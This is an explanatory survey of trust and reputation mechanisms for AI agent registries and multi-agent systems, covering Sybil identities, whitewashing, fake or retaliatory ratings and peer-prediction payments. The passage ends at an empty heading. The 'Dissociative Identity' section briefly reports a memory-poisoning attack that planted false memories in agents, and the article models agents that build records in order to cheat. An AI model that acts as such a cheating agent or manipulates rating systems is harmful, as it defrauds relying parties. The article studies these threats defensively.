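# Trust and reputation mechanisms for multi-agent and federated AI systems

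## What a reputation mechanism does

A reputation mechanism collects reports about how an agent, a tool or an organisation has behaved and turns them into information that others can act on without having dealt with it before. In an online marketplace, for example, a buyer who has never met a seller looks at the ratings that earlier buyers left. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by repeatedly planning, acting and checking the outcome. An agent may need a service that its owner does not run, such as a payments agent or a database connector from an unfamiliar company, and someone has to decide whether to hand the task to that service.

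At present a person usually makes that decision. According to the introduction to the *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, a draft standard for how AI systems find tools, a user, developer or administrator finds the tool, judges whether it is useful and trustworthy, and connects it by hand. This works for a handful of well-known tools but stops working once every vendor publishes its own. How much outside evidence the decision requires depends on who governs the agents involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) bases a framework for Australia's industry department on this point. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can read its own logs and has little need for other people's opinions. When several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, or agents interact on the open internet with no central authority,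 other parties hold much of the evidence about a counterparty.

### Terms

The *subject* is the agent, tool, model or organisation whose conduct is being reported on. A *rater* is anyone who reports on a subject and has dealt with it, or claims to have. A *remote publisher* is an outside organisation or registry that sends others its own reports or summaries of its raters' reports. The *relying party* is the person, agent or registry that uses the reports to decide whether to deal with the subject.

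*Trust* is one party's own expectation about how another will behave. *Reputation* is an estimate of a subject's conduct that draws on many parties' reports. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) shows that the two can differ with a pair of sentences, "I trust you because of your good reputation" and "I trust you despite your bad reputation." Someone who says the second has private knowledge, perhaps from years of dealing with the person, and trusts it over everyone else's reports. Trust also has a scope. Alice may trust Bob to look after her child but not to fix her car, and an agent's excellent record in translation does not count as a record in bookkeeping.

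A *reputation signal* is evidence of how well a subject usually performs, such as an average rating of 4.5 from people who have used an email tool. A *security signal* is evidence that a subject is dangerous now, such as a scan that finds malware in the tool's current version. The same record can contain both. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, which it calls servers, and its project runs a public registry of them. *MCP Registry Aggregators*, the registry's documentation for outside catalogues, includes a sample entry with a user rating, a download count, and the date and result of a security scan. The main reason to keep the two kinds of signal separate is that a good average rating does not offset a malware finding.

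### From identity to decision

A reputation mechanism starts by establishing lasting identities, because a report is useful only if it attaches to something that will still be recognisable next time. *An Architecture for Reputation Reporting* (Borenstein and Kucherawy, 2013), an internet standard that grew out of anti-spam work, discusses DKIM, a cryptographic signature that ties an email to a domain name. The signature shows that the domain's owner, or the owner's agent, is using the name, but not whether the owner is honest. Bad actors tended to adopt such signatures faster than good actors did, hoping that receivers would mistake a valid signature for evidence of honesty.

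Today's agent registries are building the equivalent layer. Each name in the MCP Registry, such as com.example/server, is tied to a verified GitHub account or domain, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) took in the Agent Name Service, an open standard supported by 11 organisations that verifies agents' identities through the domain name system and the certificates websites already use. One party can still secretly control many verified names, which are known as Sybil identities.

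The mechanism next collects reports about the subject. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) lists five sources an agent can use: its own dealings with the subject, its observation of the subject's dealings with others, witness reports, the subject's position in a social network, and prejudice, which here means only judging a newcomer by its group because it has no record yet. Witness reports can lead to double counting. If Alice's opinion of a tool already includes Bob's, and Bob's includes Alice's, then one bad experience comes back to Alice looking like new evidence. Jøsang's rule is therefore that witnesses should pass on only first-hand experience. A remote publisher that mixes imported reports into its own summary breaks this rule, and a relying party that sees only the summary may be unable to tell.

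An *aggregation rule* is the formula that then turns many reports into one score or decision. The simplest, which eBay used, subtracts the number of negative ratings from the number of positive ones. Anyone can understand it, but Jøsang considers it primitive and says it gives a poor picture of the participants. Averages are slightly more refined, and statistical methods that update a prior expectation with each report are more refined still.

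The relying party also needs to weight its sources, since it has no reason to believe them all equally. People typically give their own experience more weight than hearsay. Borenstein and Kucherawy point out that a biased outside email reputation service might let malware through a company's gateway by rating a domain too kindly, or block legitimate mail by rating its sender's domain too harshly. An attacker might also take over the service without its operator knowing. They tentatively advise preferring services that disclose how they compute their results, but leave the means of disclosure outside the standard. Weighting can come before or after scoring, since a registry can weight either raw reports or scores that others have already computed.

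Before a service publishes ratings, the parties must agree on what a reply contains and what scale it uses. Under the standard, a reply to a query names the service that provides the rating, the subject, and the context in which the rating applies. It also gives a number, typically between 0 and 1, for how far the service agrees with a stated assertion, such as the standard's own example that a restaurant "serves good food". All services in a field must use the same scale so that a client can switch between them or combine their answers. Queries also leak information about clients to the service. For example, a service that answers questions about email senders learns who sends its clients mail.

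The last step is the relying party's decision. In the email design, the receiving system combines the reputation score with its existing local rules. Jøsang uses the example of an old, fraying rope to show why the score alone cannot determine the decision. A sensible person would refuse to climb down the rope from the third floor in a fire drill, but would use it in a real fire. The person's estimate of the rope's reliability is the same in both cases, but the alternatives are different. He calls the estimate *reliability trust* and the willingness to act on it *decision trust*.

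Jøsang and a colleague, Lo Presti, put this into a formula as an illustration. Let p be the probability that a deal succeeds, G the gain if it does, and λ a number that grows with the decision-maker's caution. The largest share of capital the decision-maker will risk is then

F = p^(λ/G).

With λ at 10,000 and p at 0.9, a party would risk about 59% of its capital at a gain factor of 2,000 and about 12% at a gain factor of 500, although its estimate of reliability is the same in both cases. Few reputation models include a rule for acting on a score, and the research covers how to compute scores much more thoroughly than how to use them. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir report that Balke and colleagues tried to classify models by five stages, from recording a transaction to adapting one's behaviour afterwards, but gave up on classifying the final stage because the models they surveyed offered no clear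 strategies for it.

### Who holds the reports

On a central platform, a single operator collects all the ratings, applies one formula and shows everyone the same scores. Because the operator usually handles the transaction too, it can check that a rater bought something. Everyone depends on the operator's competence and good faith.

A peer-to-peer network has no central operator. Each participant keeps a record of its own dealings and answers questions about them, and a relying party has to find the participants who have dealt with the subject. It rarely finds them all, and Jøsang notes that the score is usually based on a subset of ratings, often from the relying party's own neighbourhood in the network. Two relying parties can therefore calculate different scores for the same subject without either making a mistake.

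In a federation of registries, each registry is a central platform for its own users and a remote publisher for everyone else's. For example, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2025) described the MCP Registry as a central place where tool makers publish information about themselves, which public and private "subregistries" can build on. The central registry checks who owns a name. It leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the code and to downstream catalogues, which may also add ratings. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* is one of those catalogues, and its documentation lists ratings, usage statistics and security audits among the things a subregistry can add. Each subregistry puts these additions in a custom field under its own name. The sample format does not require a rating of 4.5 to mean the same thing in two subregistries, so it lacks the shared scale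 that Borenstein and Kucherawy considered necessary in 2013.

Other designs divide the work differently. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five, including the central MCP Registry, Microsoft's enterprise directory, and distributed systems with no single host. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), a root body holds no data about individual agents and only maintains the list of registries that others may trust. Search services copy agent data from those registries and filter candidates by whether the registry is trusted, whether the agent's registration is active, whether it has expired, and what level of authentication the agent supports. None of these criteria measures how well the agent has performed, so that evidence has to come from another source. In a federation, it is often an aggregate score from a publisher whose raters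 the relying party cannot see.

### From auctions to agents

By 2000 eBay had more than four million auctions running at any time, mostly between people who would never deal with each other again. After a sale, buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1, and the running total appeared beside each person's screen name. The total gave a seller a reason to ship even to a buyer who would never return, because the next buyer would see the seller's record. Moving reputations between sites was difficult from the start. Amazon at first let people import their eBay ratings but stopped after eBay protested that the ratings were its property.

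File-sharing networks removed the central operator, though Napster kept a central directory. Gnutella and Freenet spread even the search for files across their users' machines. Users faced viruses, people who downloaded without sharing anything, and decoy files that had a song's title but contained only silence or noise. Jøsang describes using reputation to find out which peers offer good files and which give reliable information about the others. A federation of registries has the same two tasks, with publishers in place of peers.

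Researchers on software agents had begun earlier. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) traces the formal study of trust in computing to a 1994 framework by Marsh, in which an agent holds trust as a quantity and updates it with experience. Dozens of models followed for open multi-agent systems, where agents don't know each other's intentions. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir tabulated 25 models, including eBay's, by what their designers assumed about cheating. Despite the uncertainty about intentions, eleven of the models made no provision for cheating, so a witness in them could be mistaken but never dishonest.

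The current wave of protocols lets agents built on language models find, instruct and pay each other. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) has each agent publish a card that describes its identity and skills, and leaves vetting to whoever deploys it. The Agent Payments Protocol, from Google, PayPal and others, requires a signed authorisation for each purchase. It does not standardise reputation either, but Hu and Rong observe that chargebacks and other outcomes feed payment companies' risk systems, which amounts to a reputation mechanism outside the protocol. ERC-8004, a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, does include a public registry of feedback. *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* (Southern, 2026) reports that a coalition including Google, Microsoft and GitHub published the draft discovery standard in June 2026. The August version, *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha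 and Smith, 2026), moves the choice of tools into dedicated search services that can draw on signals such as the publisher's identity and patterns of use, so usage can count in a tool's favour even if nobody has rated it.

### Other grounds for trust

Hu and Rong compare reputation with five other reasons a relying party might have to accept a stranger's offer. The weakest is a *claim*, the subject's own description of itself, such as an A2A card. It takes almost no effort to make, and a liar can make one as easily as anyone. A *brief* is a credential, ideally signed by an independent issuer. It is harder to fake, but if the issuer is slow to withdraw it, it can remain in force after the subject's good behaviour has ended. A *proof* is evidence that the relying party can check for itself, such as an attestation from secure hardware that a particular program ran. It can show that a computation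 followed its rules without showing whether those rules were harmful.

A *stake* is a deposit that the subject forfeits for misbehaving. It deters subjects that care about the money, unless they stand to gain more by cheating. *Constraint* means limiting what the subject can do, typically by running it in a sealed environment with few permissions. This reduces the need to trust the subject but makes it somewhat less useful.

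Unlike these mechanisms, reputation can cover qualities that nobody knows how to prove, such as whether an agent's summaries are any good, and it can track a subject whose behaviour changes. But it requires honest raters, lasting identities and subjects who care about future business. Because it relies on past behaviour, it cannot prevent a first disaster, and a patient cheat can behave well in many small deals in order to betray someone in a large one. Hu and Rong conclude that reputation should be "a layered signal, never a single gate": it may affect how high a subject ranks, how many requests it may handle and how often someone checks its work, but it should never replace basic safeguards. Their blueprint departs slightly from this by lifting the limits on newcomers who have a minimum reputation and a small deposit, for tasks of moderate risk such as small reversible payments. They analysed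 protocol designs and earlier research but did not test the mechanisms against attackers, so their comparison is better evidence of how each mechanism can fail than of how often it does.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a home registry, which lists tools for one organisation's agents, is deciding whether to list a tool. The registry has a short record from its own trial, and three remote publishers have sent totals from their users.

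| Source | Good uses | Bad uses |
|---|---|---|
| Home registry's own record | 8 | 2 |
| Publisher North | 90 | 10 |
| Publisher South | 40 | 0 |
| Publisher East | 0 | 30 |

The tool is the subject and the home registry is the relying party. Apparently, South's users had only good experiences with the tool and East's had only bad ones. East's users may have tried a broken version or given the tool a job it does badly, or they may all be one competitor using 30 names. The tool's perfect record at South could come from 40 satisfied customers or from the tool's own maker. The home registry has only the totals and its own ten uses of the tool to compare them with.

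## Deciding who or what the reputation belongs to

A reputation attaches to a name, but one party may hold many names at once, as when the 30 bad reports from Publisher East all come from a single competitor. A party may also use many names in succession, dropping each when its record goes bad. For a score to be reliable, different names must therefore belong to different parties, so that 30 reports reflect 30 experiences, and names must be hard to replace, so that a party cannot easily escape a bad record. AI agents add a further difficulty because an operator can change everything behind a name while keeping the name.

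### Many names at once

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) asks whether a computer on a network can tell that two strangers are really two parties. Its model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography works, so a stranger can prove it is the same party as before. The model excludes a central authority that certifies identities, as well as direct physical links, which would serve the same purpose.

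Without an authority, a participant can test directly whether different names belong to different parties. The test must demand something one party could not do under two names, such as solving a hard puzzle before a deadline. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 50 times that participant's computing power can pass as 50 parties. The tests must also run simultaneously. Otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to get any number of names accepted, one after another.

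The participant can instead accept strangers whom others vouch for. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, an attacker who controls q accepted names can vouch for any number of new ones. Even an attacker with one ordinary machine can get multiple names accepted if the honest participants run their tests at different times, because it can show a different name to each group of q participants. With 100 honest participants and q = 5, it can get 20 names accepted.

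Douceur concludes that a network without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and the number of participants required to vouch for an identity exceeds the number of faulty participants in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. He also warns that many systems implicitly rely on an authority. One storage system of the time identified machines by their internet addresses, and so depended on the body that allocated them. Agent registries that verify domain names likewise depend on the domain name system, which does not limit how many names one party may buy. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports widespread Sybil-style manipulation on ERC-8004, the Ethereum feedback registry that anyone may join.

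### Many names in succession

Whitewashing is profitable when an operator would earn more under a new name, after paying for it, than under the damaged one. Suppose a registry sends each agent 1,000 requests a month multiplied by its score, and the agent's operator earns $1 per request. New agents start with a score of 0.5, and a new name costs $20. An operator whose agent's score has fallen to 0.2 earns $200 a month under the old name but would earn $480 in the first month under a new one, after the $20 cost, so the operator switches.

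The starting score also affects whether an operator cheats in the first place. An agent with a score of 0.9 and ten months of business ahead earns $9,000 by working honestly, assuming for simplicity that scores don't change. Cheating once and starting again under a new name earns $4,980 plus whatever the operator steals, so cheating is more profitable if the theft brings in over $4,020. If new agents start at 0.1 instead, starting again earns only $980, and the theft must bring in over $8,020. The operator with the damaged score of 0.2 would now also earn more by keeping its old name. But every honest newcomer would start at $100 a month instead of $500.

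Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that communities with free name changes cannot avoid some loss of this kind. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheaters earn nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves permanently and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of each name, and anyone can take a new name for free.

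With permanent names, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had just misbehaved, and cooperation would be nearly complete. Free names break this rule because a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single act of cheating, but then one malicious player or one mistyped key ruins the community. Friedman and Resnick found that a convention of "paying your dues" holds up better. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway, and nobody who has paid these dues wants to take a new name and pay them again. The average payoff per round is then about

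1 − α/(2 − α),

where 1 would be full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the payoff is about 0.95. Over an average stay of ten rounds, each player loses roughly half of what one cooperative round is worth. In a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. So cheap names make communities distrust newcomers, but most of the cooperation survives. The model assumes an accurate public history, which is more than a registry has when it relies on other people's reports.

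Cairn, a live service in which agents rate the tools and data sources they use, shows one way to address the problem in practice. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) explains that an unrated tool scores 0.5 and a tool with a single worst-possible rating scores 0.458. If only the score mattered, a tool with one bad rating would therefore do better under a new name. For this reason, Cairn publishes a confidence figure beside each score and by default recommends only tools whose confidence is at least 0.3. An unrated tool has a confidence of zero, but under Cairn's formula two fresh ratings based on direct use raise it to 0.4. Someone who can supply two such ratings from names they control can therefore easily reach the threshold.

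A long, good record does not always protect customers either. In the model that Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, develop, a better reputation brings an agent more business. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business. A cheat takes a larger share θ once and then starts again with little business. Reputation therefore raises both the future income that a cheat gives up and the amount it can steal today. When reputations change slowly and there is no deposit, the balance depends on whether

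θ > f/(1 − β),

where β is how much the agent values next period's income relative to this period's. The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee forever. With the fee at 0.06 and the stealable share at 0.7, which are the values they use in their simulations, the fees are worth 1.2 at a β of 0.95, and a better reputation makes cheating less attractive. At a β of 0.9 they are worth only 0.6, and each improvement in reputation makes cheating more tempting. The agent may still stay honest, but a registry should not assume that its best-rated agents have the least reason to cheat.

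### What the remedies leave open

An entry fee makes each new name cost money, but it works poorly when participants differ in wealth. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich players value money at a hundredth of what poor players do, so a fee high enough to keep the rich honest shuts out the poor. Paying the fees back to existing members seems fairer, but it encourages people to stay only for the payments, and those who expect a short stay still lose out. No affordable fee stops operators who expect to steal more than the fee plus what they would earn by staying honest.

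A deposit costs an honest operator less than a fee of the same size, because the operator gets it back. But somebody must detect misconduct and decide when to seize the money, and locking up money makes honest work less profitable. Gatta and colleagues show for slowly changing reputations that a larger deposit never widens the range of reputations at which cheating pays, provided the cost of locking up the money stays below the fee income. They leave open whether a larger deposit could encourage cheating beyond that point. In their simulations, forcing a cheat to start again under a new name generally deters better than letting it continue under the old one. A forced restart destroys the cheat's whole record, whereas one bad report may do little damage to a long good record.

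A system that relies on vouching must still decide which vouchers to trust. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for payments between agents, limits how much trust honest agents extend to any region of the network, so a malicious agent cannot increase what they stand to lose by surrounding itself with thousands of Sybil identities. An agent that wins honest partners' trust can still steal up to that limit.

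Verifying the operator, for instance through a company registration, makes a new identity slower to obtain and gives victims someone to pursue. It doesn't stop an operator from registering a second company, and it excludes people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers for these people. An intermediary checks a person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per community. The cryptographic method works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so the intermediary never learns which pseudonym it signed. Someone could still obtain extra pseudonyms by borrowing other people's identities.

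Probation starts newcomers on small jobs or gives them a low initial score. It burdens honest newcomers, and a patient cheat can wait until it ends. Friedman and Resnick found that low initial stakes are less efficient than dues, because low stakes waste business, whereas dues transfer value from newcomers to established members. *AgentReputation* (2026), a framework for agents that write and review software, still lists how to treat newcomers without a record as an open challenge.

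### When the agent behind the name changes

These remedies assume that a name refers to the same system over time. But an operator can replace an agent's language model, rewrite its system prompt (its standing instructions), edit its memory or give it new tools without changing its name. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that this makes reputation unsuited to language model agents. Their position goes further than Hu and Rong's 2025 comparison of trust mechanisms, which gave reputation a supporting role.

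Their argument begins with what reputation does. It informs strangers, and it also punishes. An Uber driver whose rating drops too far loses access to the platform. They list eight conditions for this to work:

- the rated party persists over time;
- its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour;
- the same parties deal with each other repeatedly;
- both the rated party and the community remember what happened;
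- others can observe its behaviour;
- a loss of reputation hurts it;
- a new identity is expensive;
- others learn from seeing it punished.

People roughly satisfy these conditions, on this account, because each person has one body that lasts, suffers and cannot be cheaply copied.

The next premise is that language model agents differ from people in four respects. First, an agent has no fixed boundary, because an operator can replace its parts one at a time. Second, its character is a role set by training and instructions. In one cited experiment, assigning a persona to a model increased its toxic output up to sixfold. Third, its memory is detachable, because the model's weights do not change in use and its memories are stored in a database that others can wipe or corrupt. One attack planted false memories with 98.2% success just by sending the agent queries. Fourth, an agent is easy to copy,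 so an operator can replace a punished agent with an identical one in seconds. A cited proof also shows that no useful score that treats all participants alike can withstand Sybil identities.

Hu and colleagues then match these features to the conditions that they break.

| What fails | Features responsible | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what a record describes | Replaceable parts, cheap copies | Persistent identity, expensive identity |
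| Predicting behaviour from the record | Replaceable parts, changeable character | Continuity of behaviour, repeated dealings, informative observation |
| Correcting behaviour by punishment | Detachable memory, cheap copies | Memory, sensitivity to loss, learning from others' punishment |

A high score then does harm, because users trust an agent with larger tasks based on a record that may describe something else. Agents can also build a record from many trivial jobs within hours, which would defeat a probation period that counts transactions. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents, and want limits set in advance, continuous monitoring, and automatic intervention when an agent departs from its declared behaviour.

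The paper answers seven objections. Companies have reputations without having bodies, but their owners and staff bear the consequences. Marketplace reviews work because goods are stable and manufacturers are liable for defects. Holding the operator responsible works while there is an identifiable operator, but the paper expects longer chains of delegation and eventually agents with no owner. Better training may make an agent's character steadier, but its parts can still be replaced. Continual learning could give agents a lasting memory, but it would also make their behaviour drift. Human identity is fluid too, but nobody can copy a person or reset one to an earlier state. The last objection is that the paper's comparison with dissociative identity disorder may seem to some to trivialise patients' suffering. The paper replies that the comparison is with the problem of assigning responsibility,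 which courts have never settled for such patients, and not with the patients' experience.

This argument's claim about punishment seems too strong. If a company's reputation works because people lose money, an agent's reputation can work because its operator loses money. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, whoever controls the agent stays honest when cheating costs more than it brings in, and the agent does not need to feel anything. The argument does apply to agents whose operators nobody can reach. Hu and colleagues also cite Friedman and Resnick for the claim that cooperation collapses when names are free, which overstates the result, since most cooperation survives.

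The premise about replaceable parts has stronger support. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes experiments in which agents lost the system prompt that set their assigned identity. They then identified themselves as the underlying model but continued to do apparently appropriate work, so an outside rater could easily have missed the change. The experiments covered one family of models in one software setup, so how often this happens elsewhere is unknown.

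### Does RepuNet refute the argument?

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that a reputation system called RepuNet kept language model agents cooperating. The study ran 20 agents on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent had a name and a short character description, and in the first game ten were self-interested and ten altruistic, according to the longer 2025 version of the paper. After each meeting, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner and another of itself, and decided whether to stay connected to the partner. It could also gossip to another agent, which judged how credible the gossip was. The language model was prompted to make all these judgements, and no scoring formula was used.

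The agents played three games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 3 each and two cheats earned 1 each, while a lone cheat earned 5 and its partner earned nothing. In the second, agents chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor handed over money that doubled, and the recipient could break its promise about how to divide it. The table shows the cooperation rate over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

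| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reputations without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip without reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Reputation accounts for most of the effect, and gossip adds little. (The paper's text says cooperation without reputations was below 20%, which is true only of the last row.) The prisoner's dilemma gave similar results on two other models, with cooperation rising from 0.10 to 0.95 on Qwen3 plus and from 0.25 to 0.95 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the energy game, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so agents left to themselves may not pass on many warnings.

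These are large effects, but the experiment does not test the disputed premise. The agents kept their names and descriptions throughout, and the experiment never swapped models or let cheats return under new names. Hu and colleagues give much the same reply, that RepuNet shows reputation working when its preconditions hold. However, the results count against part of their claim about punishment. The models' weights stayed fixed, yet the agents behaved differently when they kept records of reputation, so written records can apparently have some of the effect that Hu and colleagues attribute only to lived experience. Even that is uncertain, because RepuNet's prompts tell agents to assess themselves on honesty and willingness to help, and the wording alone may have encouraged cooperation. A direct test would replace the model behind some of the names halfway through, or let cheats return under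 new names, and measure whether cooperation lasted.

### Operator or version

If an agent's name alone is a poor thing to rate, a registry can rate the operator or a fixed version of the agent. An operator lasts longer than any version and has income to lose. Its record can show whether it tests updates and compensates customers, but that record is a poor guide to any one of its agents.

A version's record predicts performance better. The registry takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, system prompt and tools, and starts a new record when any of them changes. Hu and colleagues recommend binding reputation to a configuration in this way and resetting it automatically after each change. They admit that nobody has settled how detailed the fingerprint should be. If it includes memory, an ordinary conversation could reset the record, but if it leaves memory out, a poisoned memory goes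 unnoticed. A model supplier may also update a hosted model without telling the operator. Frequent releases leave each version with only a few reports, and an operator could whitewash a bad record by publishing a trivial update.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It defines an agent by its lasting identity, memory and code, so the agent remains the same when its owner replaces the model. This suits someone who wants to keep a personal assistant after changing suppliers. But if the agent also keeps its reputation score, anyone deciding whether to trust it would see a score based partly on the previous model's work.

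Keeping records for both the version and the operator deals with some of these problems. The version's record can guide predictions, while the operator's can set each new version's starting score, so that a trivial update does not erase the past. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes an identity that would support this, combining fingerprints of the algorithm and of behaviour with cryptographic keys and a liable party. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) found that earlier work had not fully solved the problem of verifiably linking user, code and responsibility.

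In the running example, suppose the home registry, North and South all used version 1 of the tool, and East's users had version 2. Version 1 then has 138 good uses out of 150, or 92%, and version 2 has none out of 30. Pooling the two gives 138 out of 180, or 77%, which describes neither version. If the home registry is about to list version 2, East's reports are the only direct evidence it has, whoever wrote them.

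## Getting honest reports

East's 30 bad reports are evidence about the tool only if their writers used it and described it truthfully. Raters often have little reason to do either. Writing a report takes effort, and the benefit goes to others. *Reputation in Multi Agent Systems and the Incentives to Provide Feedback* (Heitz and König, 2009) points out that a self-interested agent can lose by reporting at all. A warning about a cheat spares the agent's competitors the loss it suffered, and praise for a good partner raises that partner's standing relative to the agent's own.

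People also distort their reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) cites the wish to be nice, fear of retaliation and conflicts of interest, as when a restaurant owner's friends review the restaurant. Rewarding people for each report increases the number of reports but not their quality. At Slashdot, a news site where users earned points for moderating comments, staff noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments.

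### Silence and retaliation on eBay

eBay's two-way ratings were voluntary. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, examined 36,233 sales from early 1999. Buyers rated the seller in about 52% of them, which is more than self-interest would predict, and 99.1% of those ratings were positive. Some of this was probably courtesy, but some may have been fear. Sellers gave a neutral or negative rating in about 1.2% of all sales, but hit back with a negative one 19.4% of the time after receiving a neutral or negative rating themselves. This is not proof of revenge, since a parcel lost in the post annoys both sides.

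The order and timing of ratings help to distinguish retaliation from a bad experience on both sides. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. When both sides reported a problem, the seller's rating came second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers' negative ratings came a median of 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer, but 2.98 days after a positive one. The correlation between the two sides' ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. If shared bad experiences alone explained why the ratings matched, the order should have made little difference.

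Bolton and colleagues compared two ways to reduce retaliation. Blind feedback hides each rating until the other side can no longer react to it. The other method, which eBay adopted in 2007, lets buyers add ratings that sellers cannot answer with ratings of their own. Either change might discourage satisfied customers who rate partly to get a good rating back, and complaints would then be overrepresented in the record. Retaliation is less of a danger when agents rate tools that don't rate them, although a tool's operator could still deny access to an agent that rates the tool poorly.

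### Proof of interaction

A registry can require anyone filing a report to show that they dealt with the subject. eBay introduced this rule for negative ratings in February 1999 and for all ratings a year later. An agent registry could ask for a payment receipt or a record signed by both sides. This stops people from inventing an interaction, which is the easiest way to lie.

Proof that an interaction took place does not show that the report about it is true. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents sign records of their inputs, tool calls and results, but acknowledges that a signature only shows who is responsible for a record. A receipt also doesn't show that the buyer and seller were separate parties. A tool's maker can buy its own tool under another name and get the money back, so each fake review costs only the transaction fee.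 At two cents a transaction, South's 40 good uses would cost the maker 80 cents.

A rule that requires proof of payment for feedback can exclude real victims. In Resnick and Zeckhauser's sample, 30 of the 111 negative comments concerned sellers who had backed out of the sale, and the buyers in those cases may have had no payment to show. On at least one live registry, little of the feedback includes proof of payment.

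### Staked reports

Raters can also stake money or reputation, which they lose if a report is found to be false. Suppose a false complaint is worth $5 to a competitor, and a liar has a 5% chance of losing the stake. The stake must exceed $100 to make lying unprofitable. Many honest critics would then stay silent, because they must put up the same stake, gain nothing from the report, and lose the money if the arbitrator gets the case wrong.

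Such a low chance of settlement is plausible. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes a system in which reviewers stake reputation on their assessments and the system destroys what they lose. In simulations, the system rarely settled criticism because the necessary evidence was seldom available. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, needs no evidence because it deducts one reputation point from the voter for every down-vote on an answer. This discourages careless criticism but penalizes correct critics as much as malicious ones.

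A system can judge reports by agreement among raters instead of by evidence. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of language models that rank one another's answers. A model must pass tests and stake reputation before it may rank, and its reputation then depends partly on how well its rankings match the consensus. This method can score every report, but a model loses reputation when it is right and most of the others are wrong. Staking adds a penalty for false reports but no way to identify them.

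### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2005) proposed paying each rater according to how well the rater's report predicts that of another rater, the reference rater. This method needs no evidence about the subject.

Suppose that good and bad tools are equally common and a rater's impression is right 80% of the time. After a good impression, the tool is good with probability 0.8. The probability that another rater also has a good impression is therefore

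0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

After a bad impression, the probability that the reference rater reports "good" is 0.32. The registry does this calculation, so the rater only has to report "good" or "bad". The registry then pays the rater the natural logarithm of the probability it had given to the reference rater's actual report. This is ln 0.68, or about −0.39, if the two reports match, and ln 0.32, or about −1.14, if they differ.

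If the reference rater is honest, a rater with a good impression who reports "good" expects

0.68 × (−0.39) + 0.32 × (−1.14) ≈ −0.63.

Reporting "bad" instead makes a match only 32% likely, and the expected score falls to

0.32 × (−0.39) + 0.68 × (−1.14) ≈ −0.90.

The figures are the same for a rater with a bad impression. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else stays honest. The scores are negative, but the registry can add 1.14 to each so that nobody has to pay, without changing the incentives.

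In this symmetric case, paying raters for agreeing would also work, but it fails when most experiences are good. In an example from Miller and colleagues, good products please 85% of users and poor ones please 45%. A user who has a bad experience thinks there is a 54% chance that the next user will be pleased, so a reward for agreement would favour a false report of "good". Under the logarithmic score, a report of "good" makes the registry predict a 71% chance that the next user will be pleased, which the unhappy user knows is too high. The user therefore expects to score slightly more by reporting honestly, though the difference is less than a tenth of a point.

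Payments must also be large enough to make testing worthwhile. In the 80% example, a rater who says "good" without trying the tool expects a score of about −0.76, which is 0.14 lower than an honest tester's. If testing costs $2, the registry must pay at least about $15 per point. Larger payments can also outweigh bribes. Since a rater loses 0.27 points by reporting falsely, the registry must pay about $18 or more per point to outweigh a $5 bribe.

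### When raters collude

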